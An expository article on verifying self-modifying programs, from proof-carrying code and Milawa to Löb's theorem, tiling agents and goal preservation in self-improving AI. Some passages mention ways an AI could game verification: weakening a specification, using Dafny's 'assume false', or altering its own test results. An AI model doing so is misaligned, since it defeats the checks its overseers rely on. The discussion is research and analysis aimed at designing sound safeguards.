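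Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns checks that run a program on a limited set of inputs. For any such check that accepts correct results, there is a series of programs that are right on all the tested inputs and wrong elsewhere. This is true, and the wrong price formulas that fit every test illustrate it. He notes that whether a real system behaves this way is an empirical question. His further claim, that any check that finishes in finite time can cover only part of a program's behaviour, is false for a check that reads the program's text. A gate can work out the price of a parcel at every weight from the four lines of the parcel program, without running it.

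## Accepting a change only with a proof

The designer can ask whoever proposes a successor to supply a proof that it has the required property. The gate then only has to check the proof, one step at a time, rather than find reasons to accept the program from its text, which can be very hard. Finding a proof can take ingenuity, luck or years of computing, but checking one is mechanical. The same small checker can be used for every successor, and it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a careful engineer, a random search or somebody who wishes the designer harm.

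### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s for operating systems. The kernel, the part of the system with access to all of the computer's memory, can save time by running small programs that users supply, but a faulty one could damage anything in that memory. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives the example of a kernel that stores a tag and a value for each user's process. The user's program may read both but may change the value only if the tag is not 0.

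This rule is the safety policy. The kernel's designer publishes it along with a precondition, which lists what a program can rely on when it starts. Here the kernel gives the program an address, `entry`, where the tag is, and the value is 8 bytes further on. The precondition is:

```
entry is readable, and
entry + 8 is readable, and
if memory[entry] is not 0, then entry + 8 is writable
```

The following program, slightly simpler than theirs, adds 1 to the value if the tag allows it:

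```
1  place = entry + 8
2  value = memory[place]
3  tag = memory[place - 8]
4  value = value + 1
5  if tag = 0, go to 7
6  memory[place] = value
7  stop
```

The verification condition is a statement whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. A simple procedure computes it from the last line to the first. Line 6 requires `place` to be writable, but because of line 5 this matters only if the tag is not 0. Line 3 requires `place - 8` to be readable and replaces `tag` with `memory[place - 8]`. Line 2 requires `place` to be readable, and line 1 replaces `place` with `entry + 8`. The result is:

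```
entry + 8 is readable, and
entry + 8 - 8 is readable, and
if memory[entry + 8 - 8] is not 0, then entry + 8 is writable
```

This follows from the precondition if `entry + 8 - 8` equals `entry`. The processor's numbers start again at 0 after 2<sup>64</sup> - 1, so the proof must also use the part of the full precondition that says `entry` is a valid 64-bit number. The user's theorem prover finds this proof and attaches it to the program. The kernel recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that condition.

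If somebody deletes the test in line 5, the condition requires `entry + 8` to be writable in every case. This doesn't follow from the precondition, so nobody can supply a valid proof. If somebody changes line 4 to add 1,000 instead of 1, the condition stays the same and the old proof is still valid. The kernel's policy protects memory but doesn't specify which number belongs there, so the kernel correctly accepts the altered program.

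Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, short programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Checking a filter's proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. It ran about ten times faster than in the standard interpreter, which checks each memory access, and about 25% faster than with checks inserted into its code. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 messages compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. At about 1,000 messages a second, that took about one second and half a minute, respectively.

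The checker was only about five pages of C. But the filters were tiny, with at most 47 instructions and no loops, and their proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, works through a program with a loop. For such a program, the producer also has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round of the loop. The proof covers any number of rounds by showing that the invariant holds before the first round and that each round preserves it. Finding invariants is difficult in general, and Necula doubted that the approach would scale to realistic programs unless compilers generated the proofs along with the code. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* describes a later system whose proofs were 10 to 40% of the size of the code.

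### Programs that overwrite their own instructions

Proof-carrying code, like most methods of proving programs correct, assumes that a program's text stays the same while it runs. A program that overwrites its own instructions breaks this assumption:

```
100  x = 1
101  write the instruction "x = 2" to address 100
102  if x = 1, go to 100
103  stop
```

The second round of this program runs `x = 2`, and the program stops. Assuming that line 100 is fixed would lead to a false proof that the program never stops.

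In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a proof method that treats instructions as ordinary data in memory. Myreen (2010) explains in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* that their method allows several alternative blocks of code at one address, one of which must be in memory whenever the processor begins running code there. In the example, the first block begins with `x = 1` and ends with a jump to address 100, where the second block is by then in place. The second block begins with `x = 2` and ends by stopping. The proof can treat each block's code as fixed and only has to show that the right block is present at each jump.

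Cai and his colleagues checked the method and many small examples in Coq. Their theorems guarantee that a program's result is right if it finishes, but not that it finishes. They also left out the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of recently read instructions. If the cache still holds the old line 100, the processor runs `x = 1` again and the program may never stop.

Myreen included out-of-date caches in his model of the processor. He then proved that a compiler correctly translates an eight-instruction language into machine code while the program runs. In one version, the new code can call the compiler again, which may then change the code that called it. The proofs and supporting tools came to about 12,700 lines, nearly two thirds of which he reused from earlier work.

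Myreen proved his compiler correct once, for every program it might translate. He could do this because he knew in advance all the forms its output could take. If nobody can list the possible rewrites beforehand, each one needs its own proof.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies this requirement to a program that may rewrite any part of itself. The machine that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the environment, using any existing learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The designer also supplies axioms, statements that the proofs can take for granted. They cover:

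1. how each instruction changes the state of the hardware;
2. the text of the starting program, including the proof searcher;
3. the reward for each kind of input and the cost of each operation;
4. whatever the designer knows about how the environment responds;
5. the utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect until the end of its life.

The searcher builds proofs only by operations such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic to earlier lines. It can't insert an invalid step, so checking the finished proof is trivial. The machine runs a rewrite as soon as it has proved the following:

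```
expected reward if the machine runs the rewrite now
   >  expected reward if it keeps its present program and goes on searching
```

Schmidhuber claims that any such switch is globally optimal because the second line includes the value of every rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns 1 point a day. It discovers rewrite A, which would earn 2 points a day but delete the proof searcher. If the machine waited, it would find rewrite B after ten days and earn 5 points a day from then on. Rewrite A is worth 200 points, and waiting is worth 10 + 450 = 460. The inequality is false, so the machine can't prove it from true axioms and keeps searching. If A kept the searcher and found B just as soon, it would be worth 20 + 450 = 470, and the machine would switch to A if it could prove the inequality.

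The switch is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available resources and the way the original program searches. A better rewrite may exist that this search would never find.

In a piece for Serious Science, Schmidhuber raises the objection that the theorem seems to cover only the first rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher. The reasoning behind his optimality claim also applies here. If a rewrite would lead to harmful changes later, the expected reward in the first line already includes that harm, and the machine can't prove the inequality.

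This also makes the inequality hard to prove. The machine has to reason about everything it would do from then on, with and without the rewrite, including the results of searches it hasn't carried out. Some cases are easier, such as a rewrite that only makes one routine faster. But even for these, the designer has to write down the hardware's behaviour and what she knows about the environment as axioms.

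The search is the other main obstacle. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs less time. In the simplest version, each extra bit halves a program's share of the time, so a 50-bit program that needs one second of running time would take about 36 million years to finish. A rewrite could speed up the search, but the machine has to find the first useful rewrite at the original speed. Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of growth, but this result ignores constant factors, however large.

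### From a virtual machine to testing by experience

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. In 2011 and 2012 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published first steps towards one. A program that reasons about itself needs access to its running state as well as its text, but in most programming languages the interpreter hides much of that state. They designed a small self-referential language, and a virtual machine to run it, so that a program could inspect and replace the running code. This dealt with self-reference but did not make useful proofs easier to find.

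In 2016 Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed a system without such proofs, which they called experience-based AI. They objected that researchers studying self-improvement usually take an agent and a proposed rewrite as given and ask only whether the agent can prove the rewrite beneficial, leaving out how it comes up with good rewrites. In their proposal, a system constantly adds very small pieces of knowledge, tests them against experience and removes those that do badly. The designer influences its growth mainly by educating it, which means giving it tasks and testing how well it has understood them.

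This is much easier to build, but it lacks the guarantee that a proof provides. The same is true of the later Darwin Gödel Machine, which makes much larger changes.

### Milawa, a chain of proof checkers

In one narrow field, a working chain of programs does replace each version only after a proof. Jared Davis built Milawa, a theorem prover, at the University of Texas and described it in his 2009 dissertation. It starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only primitive rules, two of which are:

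```
axiom:  (not A) or A
cut:    from "A or B" and "(not A) or C", conclude "B or C"
```

With A in place of C, these two rules turn "A or B" into "B or A". The first checker has to see every step each time a proof uses this exchange. A more powerful checker could accept the exchange as a single step, which makes proofs shorter. Before the new checker takes over, the current one has to accept a proof of this statement:

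```
if the new checker accepts a proof of F,
then F also has a proof that uses only the primitive rules
```

The proof for the exchange shows how to replace the single step with primitive steps. The new checker then takes over and checks the proof for its own successor.

Milawa has eleven levels, so its checker is replaced ten times. The second level adds shortcuts in simple logic, like the exchange. Later levels add reasoning by cases and rewriting, which replaces an expression with an equal one, and the last adds induction. Davis wrote all these checkers himself, and the proofs needed to move through the levels take up about 4 gigabytes. The kernel, the fixed program that accepts definitions, checks proofs and installs new checkers, is about 2,000 lines of Lisp.

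A fault in the primitive rules or in the kernel would undermine every level. Myreen and Davis therefore built a Lisp system with about 7,500 lines of verified machine code. Milawa took more than five days to get through all the levels on this system, about eight times as long as on an ordinary Lisp system. In 2015 they published a proof, checked in HOL4, that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's source code follows it. Together with the proof for the Lisp system, this proves that every theorem Milawa prints when running on that system is true. Users still have to trust HOL4 and the formal description of the processor.

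Milawa's condition for a switch is much weaker than the Gödel machine's. A new checker has to be sound, but nobody has to prove that it is better, so Davis could judge which improvements were worth having. The condition is also purely mathematical, so it needs no axioms about an environment. It only compares what two checkers can prove, so no checker has to prove that everything it accepts is true, which Löb's theorem generally makes impossible.

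A designer of other self-modifying programs could divide the work in the same way, requiring proofs for what must never go wrong and using tests to measure improvement. If the proof system is sound and successors can't alter the checker, it never accepts a change that violates the required property, so mistakes can't accumulate and the property still holds after a million generations.

### Improvements that no proof can reach

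A system that accepts only proved improvements always misses some improvements. Moser and colleagues use the Gödel machine as their example. Their simple score counts only whether a program outputs 1, so any program that outputs 1 is an improvement on any program that doesn't.

Suppose a sound proof system could prove every such improvement. For any p, somebody could run p while listing all proofs, and either p would output 1 or a proof that q is an improvement on p would appear. This procedure would determine for every p whether p outputs 1, which no program can do. The gate therefore misses some true improvements. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, the designer could add them to the gate as a list and it would miss none.

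According to Schmidhuber, these limits "should not worry us", since people can't do much about an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt improvements without proof, based on tests and experience. A proof requirement would have ruled out every gain the Darwin Gödel Machine made, because nobody could prove in advance that a better editing tool would help a language model solve more tasks.

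### False axioms

A proof about a program in the world guarantees its conclusion only if the axioms are true. If an axiom of the Gödel machine states that the night price of electricity never changes, the machine may prove that it should do all its work at night, and go on doing so after the price changes. The proof remains valid, but its conclusion is now false. Contradictory axioms are worse, since ordinary logic can derive any statement from a contradiction, and any rewrite could then pass the proof requirement.

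Such mistakes occur in practice. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) that their developers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about how the proved code interacted with unproved code. Testing can find such bugs, so programs that have been proved correct still need tests.

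### Proofs written by language models

For a long time, the effort of writing proofs limited their use. When researchers in Australia proved an operating-system kernel called seL4 correct in 2009, its 8,700 lines of C needed about 200,000 lines of proof. The project took roughly 20 person-years, including the work on its tools.

Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. They suit the task well because a checker can reject every wrong attempt and the model can try again. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it meets them. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language whose tools find many of the proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, a system for proving Rust programs correct, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. The problems also differed between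 languages, so the gaps in these rates may not be due to the languages alone. On an older benchmark, where models are given the Dafny program and only have to add the hints the verifier needs, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Soon afterwards Kiran Gopinathan tested the program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. He found no memory errors in the proved code, but he found one in Lean's runtime system, which the proof assumed was correct. He also found that a malformed file could crash the archive reader, for which nobody had written a proof.

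The statement about decompression also shows how much a specification can leave out. It doesn't require compressed files to be smaller than the originals. A program that copied every file unchanged would satisfy it, since "decompressing" the copy would return the original.

The empty list from GenProg's sorting program would likewise satisfy a specification that requires only that the output be in order. Also requiring the output to contain every item may not be enough. A designer sorting customers by age, for example, may want customers of the same age to stay in their original order, and a proof checker cannot detect that she left this requirement out of the specification.

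Models can also help write specifications, but it is harder to know when they have succeeded. Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, tests code, specifications and proofs separately. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's now-obsolete o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, an adequate specification for 51.0%, and a successful proof for only 3.6%. However, a model can safely make repeated attempts at a proof, because a checker rejects invalid ones. To score a specification, the benchmark needs a reference that people have already written and checked, and a designer who needs a model to write her specification doesn't have one.

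A designer can test a specification on examples to see whether it allows results she knows are wrong. She can also have two people write specifications separately and look for a proof that the two are equivalent, although both people may misunderstand the task in the same way. The model must not be able to edit the specification, because it could weaken it to make the proof easier. The gate must also reject code that uses statements such as Dafny's `assume false`, which lets the verifier prove anything that follows.

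A mistake in the specification is especially hard to remove from a chain of proved successors. The parcel company's specification contains the clerk's £90, so a successor that charges the intended £9 has no valid proof and the gate rejects it. The designer can correct the price only if she has kept the power to change the specification from outside the chain.

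## Trusting a successor that reasons for itself

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that its programmers ran it without knowing which moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they concluded that it would look for winning moves and be good at finding them. Any designer of a successor that finds its own plans is in the same position. Necula and Lee's proofs could cover everything a 47-instruction packet filter might do, but nobody can list in advance the plans of a successor that is better at planning than its maker.

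The maker therefore has to judge how the successor reasons. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, use the title phrase for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The phrase refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that he could not predict exactly what a character more intelligent than himself would do. So in the formal work, a proof about a successor may use statements such as "every act that the successor chooses is safe", but it can't name the act.

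### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled the problem with agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Each agent reasons in a theory T, which consists of axioms and rules of logic. T could be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also describe programs and proofs because a number can encode any text. The agent follows one rule:

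```
do act a only if T proves "a is safe"
```

Here "a is safe" is short for "if the agent does a, the designer's goal is met". The agent now considers building a successor with the same theory and the same rule. Building is an act too, so T has to prove that it is safe. The natural proof would be:

```
1  The successor does an act b only if T proves "b is safe".    from its source code
2  So for every act b that it does, T proves "b is safe".       from 1
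3  For every b: if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.        trust in T
4  So every act that the successor does is safe.                from 2 and 3
5  So building the successor is safe.                           from 4
```

(The last step assumes that the successor will do something, or that doing nothing is also safe.) Anyone who believes T's axioms will accept line 3. In this literature, an agent trusts a theory if it can prove such a line for that theory. But T can't prove line 3 about itself.

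### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin asked what one can say about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a theorem that covers every statement φ:

```
if    T proves "if T proves φ, then φ",
then  T proves φ
```

To derive it, suppose T does prove "if T proves φ, then φ". A sentence can refer to its own text, just as a program can, so there is a sentence S that reads "if T proves S, then φ". The following argument uses only steps that T can carry out:

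```
1  Suppose T proves S.
2  Then T proves "if T proves S, then φ".       this is S written out
3  T also proves "T proves S".                  T can check any proof it has
4  So T proves φ.                               from 2 and 3
5  So φ.                                        by the assumption about φ
6  Therefore, if T proves S, then φ.            from 1 to 5
7  Line 6 is S itself, so T has proved S.
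8  T can check that proof too, so φ.            from 6 and 7
```

For example, φ could be "2 + 2 = 5". If T could prove "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. If T is consistent, it therefore can't prove that its own proofs avoid even this error.

This means T can prove line 3 about an act b only if it already proves that b is safe. The agent would have to check the successor's possible acts one at a time, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that finds its own acts. Checking them this way would also fail for dangerous acts. If b is dangerous and T is sound, T doesn't prove that b is safe, so line 3 is true of b, but T can't prove it. The agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

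This problem affects even an assistant that only proves theorems. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may perform some act once it has verified a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can now infer that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can't act.

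*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects that the same argument applies to an agent's reasoning about itself. An agent that acts on its own proofs has no proof that they have any bearing on its environment. The agent needs more to approve a successor, though, because its rule then requires a proof about acts that the successor has yet to choose. For its own acts, the agent needs only a proof in T, whether or not it can show that T is sound.

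### Three generations of weaker theories

The obvious way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory than its maker's. If T0 is ordinary arithmetic, T1 can be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and T2 can be T1 plus the same assumption about T1. The theorem permits this because each theory includes such an assumption only about the one below it.

To see what the agents lose, suppose one possible act is to start a program that searches for a proof in T0 that 2 + 2 = 5 and cuts off a hospital's power if it finds one. The act is safe if T0 is consistent, but T0 can't prove its own consistency.

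| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Can approve successors that use | Can approve the search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T2 | T1 or weaker | yes |
| 2 | T1 | T0 or weaker | yes |
| 3 | T0 | only theories weaker than ordinary arithmetic | no |

The first agent approves the second because T2 includes line 3 for proofs in T1. The second approves the third in the same way. The third can still act, but it can't approve a successor with its own powers of reasoning.

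Starting with a stronger theory only postpones this. A designer can give the first agent a theory that contains T0, T1, T2 and all later ones, so that the agent may choose any of them for its successor. But the theory it chooses has a definite number, and each successor after that must use a lower-numbered one.

This loss may matter little to a designer who plans a limited number of generations. She can start at level one million, and the statements that a later theory can't prove are mostly remote from everyday work. But the scheme poorly suits a process that is supposed to produce better reasoners, because each successor's theory is weaker than the last. Milawa's checkers avoided the countdown in levels because none of them had to prove that a theory was true.

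### Comparing the successor with its maker

An agent can also compare a successor's rules with its own instead of proving that the successor is safe. A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes that an agent approve any successor that acts only on proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restrictions. The designer, reasoning from outside the chain, can see that every act in every generation is safe if T is sound. However, no generation can improve its logic, and the commenter asks whether this is too severe.

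*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* looks for a more flexible comparison in a toy model. A program X answers one of two questions: would it like some chocolate, and does it accept another program Y as its successor? X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts does too, every successor those accept does too, and so on. X may consult an oracle that always knows whether ordinary arithmetic can prove a statement. X always says yes to chocolate, so only its rule for accepting Y matters:

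| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| never | X wins but has no successors |
| Y has the same source code | X wins but rejects every improvement |
| arithmetic proves that Y is a winner | X wins but rejects itself |
| arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is" | X accepts programs that refuse chocolate |
| arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | X wins, and accepts itself and many other programs |

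Löb's theorem explains why the fourth rule fails, even though it looks reasonable. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. If arithmetic could prove that X accepts Y, it could also prove that X is a loser. The sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is" would then hold because its first half is false, so X would accept Y. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves "if it is provable that X accepts Y, then X accepts Y". By Löb's theorem, X accepts Y.

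In the fifth rule, losing in one step means refusing chocolate, and losing in two steps means accepting a program that refuses it. X can't lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on. Each stage of this argument assumes that whatever arithmetic proves is true. People studying X can assume this, but X never has to. A post from May 2025, *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to this model. Real programs don't have the model's oracle, and a real goal is much harder to define than saying yes to chocolate.

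### An unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two ways to avoid the countdown. As Weaver describes them, each produces an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. He calls them clever but a little nonstandard, and thinks their being nonstandard is probably unavoidable.

Trust needs some limit, as the procrastination paradox shows. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes how naive self-trust lets an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose an agent must make sure somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that tomorrow's version will act only after proving that the button will be pressed, and that whatever tomorrow's version proves is true. It concludes that the button will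 be pressed, so it need not press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, and nobody ever presses the button.

Parametric polymorphism, an idea of Fallenstein's also known as model polymorphism, sets a limit without naming it. T gets a new symbol, κ, for some whole number that the axioms leave open, and a new axiom for every statement φ about it:

```
if T proves φ(κ), and κ is greater than 0, then φ(κ - 1)
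```

An agent may act only if the theory T proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. Its successor follows the same rule, also using T. If κ is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the agent can check directly that nothing goes wrong in the one step it takes to build the successor, and the new axiom gives κ - 1 safe steps after the successor's act. That makes κ safe steps in total, so the agent may build the successor. The successor can approve its own successor by the same proof, and the theory never gets weaker.

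The new axiom is harmless because it only extends trust to a smaller number. It is trivially true when κ is 0. If all of T's axioms are true when κ is 5, then everything T proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the axiom requires when κ is 6. The same holds for every later number, so the designer, reasoning from outside, can conclude that nothing will go wrong for any number of steps, though the agents themselves can't prove this.

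The method also stops the procrastination. If the agent has to prove that somebody will press the button within κ steps, it can't put off pressing it even for one step, because κ might be 0. But this rules out harmless delays too. The method suits goals such as avoiding an accident better than goals that take an unknown time to reach.

### Weaver's two kinds of successor

Weaver's own repair begins with the theorem-proving assistant. The designer could let "T proves A" license any act that A would license. This isn't enough, because the machine might prove "either A is true or T proves A" without being able to prove either half, even though either half would license the act.

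Weaver therefore adds a weaker notion than truth. A statement is assertible if somebody could justify it perfectly. One may infer from A that A is assertible, but no axiom allows the reverse inference. With this restriction, a system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without conflicting with Löb's theorem. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic axioms are true, the system never shows a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. He then lets "A is assertible" license any act that A licenses, which handles both the assistant's report and the either-or case.

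A successor that acts for itself is harder to trust, because its maker has to approve all its future judgements at once. One of Weaver's suggestions is to forbid the successor to act and let it only prove theorems for its maker. Similarly, a program that modifies itself could be allowed to rewrite the part of its source code that searches for proofs, but not the part that acts on them. The designer would then give up improvements to the part that acts.

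If the successor must act, Weaver uses an endless decreasing list of numbers, κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub>, and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that success is assertible κ<sub>1</sub> times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The second uses κ<sub>2</sub>, and each criterion is slightly stricter than the one before. Any hundred of these conditions have an ordinary solution that counts down from 100, so they can't produce a contradiction. But ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the full list has only nonstandard solutions. Weaver assumes without proof that his two theorems still hold in the enlarged system.

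### An attempt in a theorem prover

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had worked on the CakeML compiler, added a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" to the proof assistant HOL4. They got around Löb's theorem by assuming that an extremely large set exists, an assumption ordinary set theory can't prove. This let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4 and show that what the logic proves is true in that model. To extend the principle to cover model polymorphism, they needed an infinite series of such assumptions.

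The wider aim was to prove a theorem about agents in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build and reprogram other robots. In an interview in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team built much of the groundwork and got a better idea of what a prototype agent would require, but this was far short of a working chain like Milawa's.

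Sharing a theory can also make an agent's behaviour depend on incidental details of its design. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* considers a chain of agents, each of which can quit, continue to the next agent or "explode". Each agent searches for proofs about these options in a set order. If arithmetic were inconsistent, the next agent's first search would succeed, even if it were looking for a proof in favour of exploding. The current agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so with some search orders it quits even though its successor would not explode. With others, it can use Löb's theorem to justify continuing. The post concludes that such shortcuts are not a robust basis for trust.

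### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent can treat its successor's conclusions as strong evidence without assuming they are always true. Removing the obstacle doesn't show that such an agent would approve a similar successor, and Armstrong didn't prove that it would.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI went further in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where programs bet on statements, and the method revises them so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited sum. One consequence is a form of self-trust:

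```
probability of φ now, supposing that the later probability of φ will exceed p,
   is at least about p
```

Suppose the method gives a statement a probability of 50% today. If we assume the method will give it more than 90% next year, today's probability rises to about 90% or higher. This is close to the trust in line 3, but without the certainty.

Logical induction has serious drawbacks for anyone who wants to build something. Its guarantee holds only in the long run, and the theorem doesn't specify how long that is. The known method is also far too slow to use. The theorem doesn't cover a successor with a new design either, because the later probabilities come from the same method after more computing. Kumar told Creighton that logical induction could still provide a satisfying solution to the problem of self-reference.

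Later work has moved from beliefs to decisions. *Seeking Collaborators*, a November 2024 project description by Abram Demski, treats tiling as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. Properties tile if, whenever a maker and its successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Such an agent has less reason to bind its successors to a different policy, because it already acts as its earlier self would have chosen. These results are about idealised agents, and applying one to a real program would require showing that the program meets its conditions.

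### Logics that block Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes the logic by dropping positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. Standard logics of belief include this principle, which corresponds to line 3 in the derivation of Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach argues that four well-known logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once they include self-referential sentences, and proposes two new logics that drop the principle. In the stronger one, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open that it knows φ. Löb's theorem then no longer follows from the axioms.

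This repair isn't available to an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T. Proofs in T can be checked within T, so the agent has positive introspection whether the designer wants it or not. The new logics also cover only an agent's own knowledge and belief, and they have no rule for approving a successor.

Both logics appear to lead to contradiction too, because they keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. The problem arises with the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, the sentence would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, which makes the sentence true. But the logic has then proved the sentence, so by the second rule the agent does know it. Richard Montague published a contradiction of this kind in 1963, and it doesn't use positive introspection. A logic for agents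 that can consider such sentences has to give up one of the other rules as well.

### Proof or experience

Many critics of this research object that real agents don't need such proofs, since companies hire people without proving that they reason correctly, and developers release programs after testing them. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, published an internal review of Fallenstein and Kumar's work together with replies. The reviewer took MIRI to believe that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical methods of robust reasoning. According to the reply, this didn't quite capture MIRI's view. The belief would be hard to defend as the reviewer put it, because the strict form of the obstacle disappears when an agent reasons with probabilities, as Armstrong observed.

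Tests can provide considerable assurance for a short chain of successors. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. To keep the total risk of a hundred rewrites under 1%, each rewrite needs a risk below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. For a billion rewrites, each would need about 300 billion such tests. Defenders of the proof-based approach therefore argue that a process with so many rewrites needs more confidence in each one than ordinary judgement can give.

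More tests also don't help if the successor can do things that its predecessors could not. Past behaviour is good evidence when the successor has the same abilities and faces the same choices. But if an agent never altered its own test results in 30,000 trials because it never found a way to, the trials are little evidence of what a successor that can find one will do. Even within one benchmark, an agent's score in the Darwin Gödel Machine was a weak guide to how well its descendants would do.

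This is a reason to examine how the successor reasons, as Deep Blue's programmers did, but the examination doesn't require a proof in the successor's own theory. Myreen and Davis proved Milawa's logic sound in HOL4, a different and stronger system that people already had reason to trust. A designer can do the same for a chain of reasoning agents if she keeps their theory and their rule for acting fixed. The Löbian obstacle returns if she wants the agents to decide for themselves, in the theory they already use, whether to replace that theory and rule too.

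## Whether a program that can change its goals would keep them

An agent that can replace its theory and its rule for acting can usually replace its goal too. Researchers studying trust in successor programs assumed a fixed goal and examined what a program could prove about reaching it. A designer also needs to know whether the tenth version will still pursue the goal she gave the first.

### Omohundro's argument

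The best-known reason to expect a program to keep its goals comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that advanced systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions. A utility function scores each outcome by how desirable it is, and the system chooses the act with the highest expected score. Replacing the utility function is also an act, so the system scores it with its current function. A version with a different goal would usually do less to achieve the current one, so the replacement scores poorly.

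*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books after an arsonist suggests it. Hardly any change could be worse when judged by the agent's original love of books.

The argument applies only to the goal. Omohundro expected such systems to improve the rest of their code, since a faster algorithm would serve the present goal from then on, and he doubted that barriers would stop them. A system barred from changing its own source code could build a separate agent to do the forbidden calculations, or add a new layer of instructions on top of the old code and change only that layer.

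He allowed three exceptions. First, a utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function is zero. Second, the function could take up so much memory that the system would benefit from deleting rarely used parts. Third, a system that faces a threat could serve its present goal by adopting a different one. It could give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the system itself, and let its opponent see the change, because an opponent who believes in the revenge may not attack.

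### Three ways to rate a change of goal

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard put the argument into mathematical form for an agent that modifies itself only if doing so strictly raises its expected utility. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed that whether such an agent would keep its goals depends on how it calculates expected utility.

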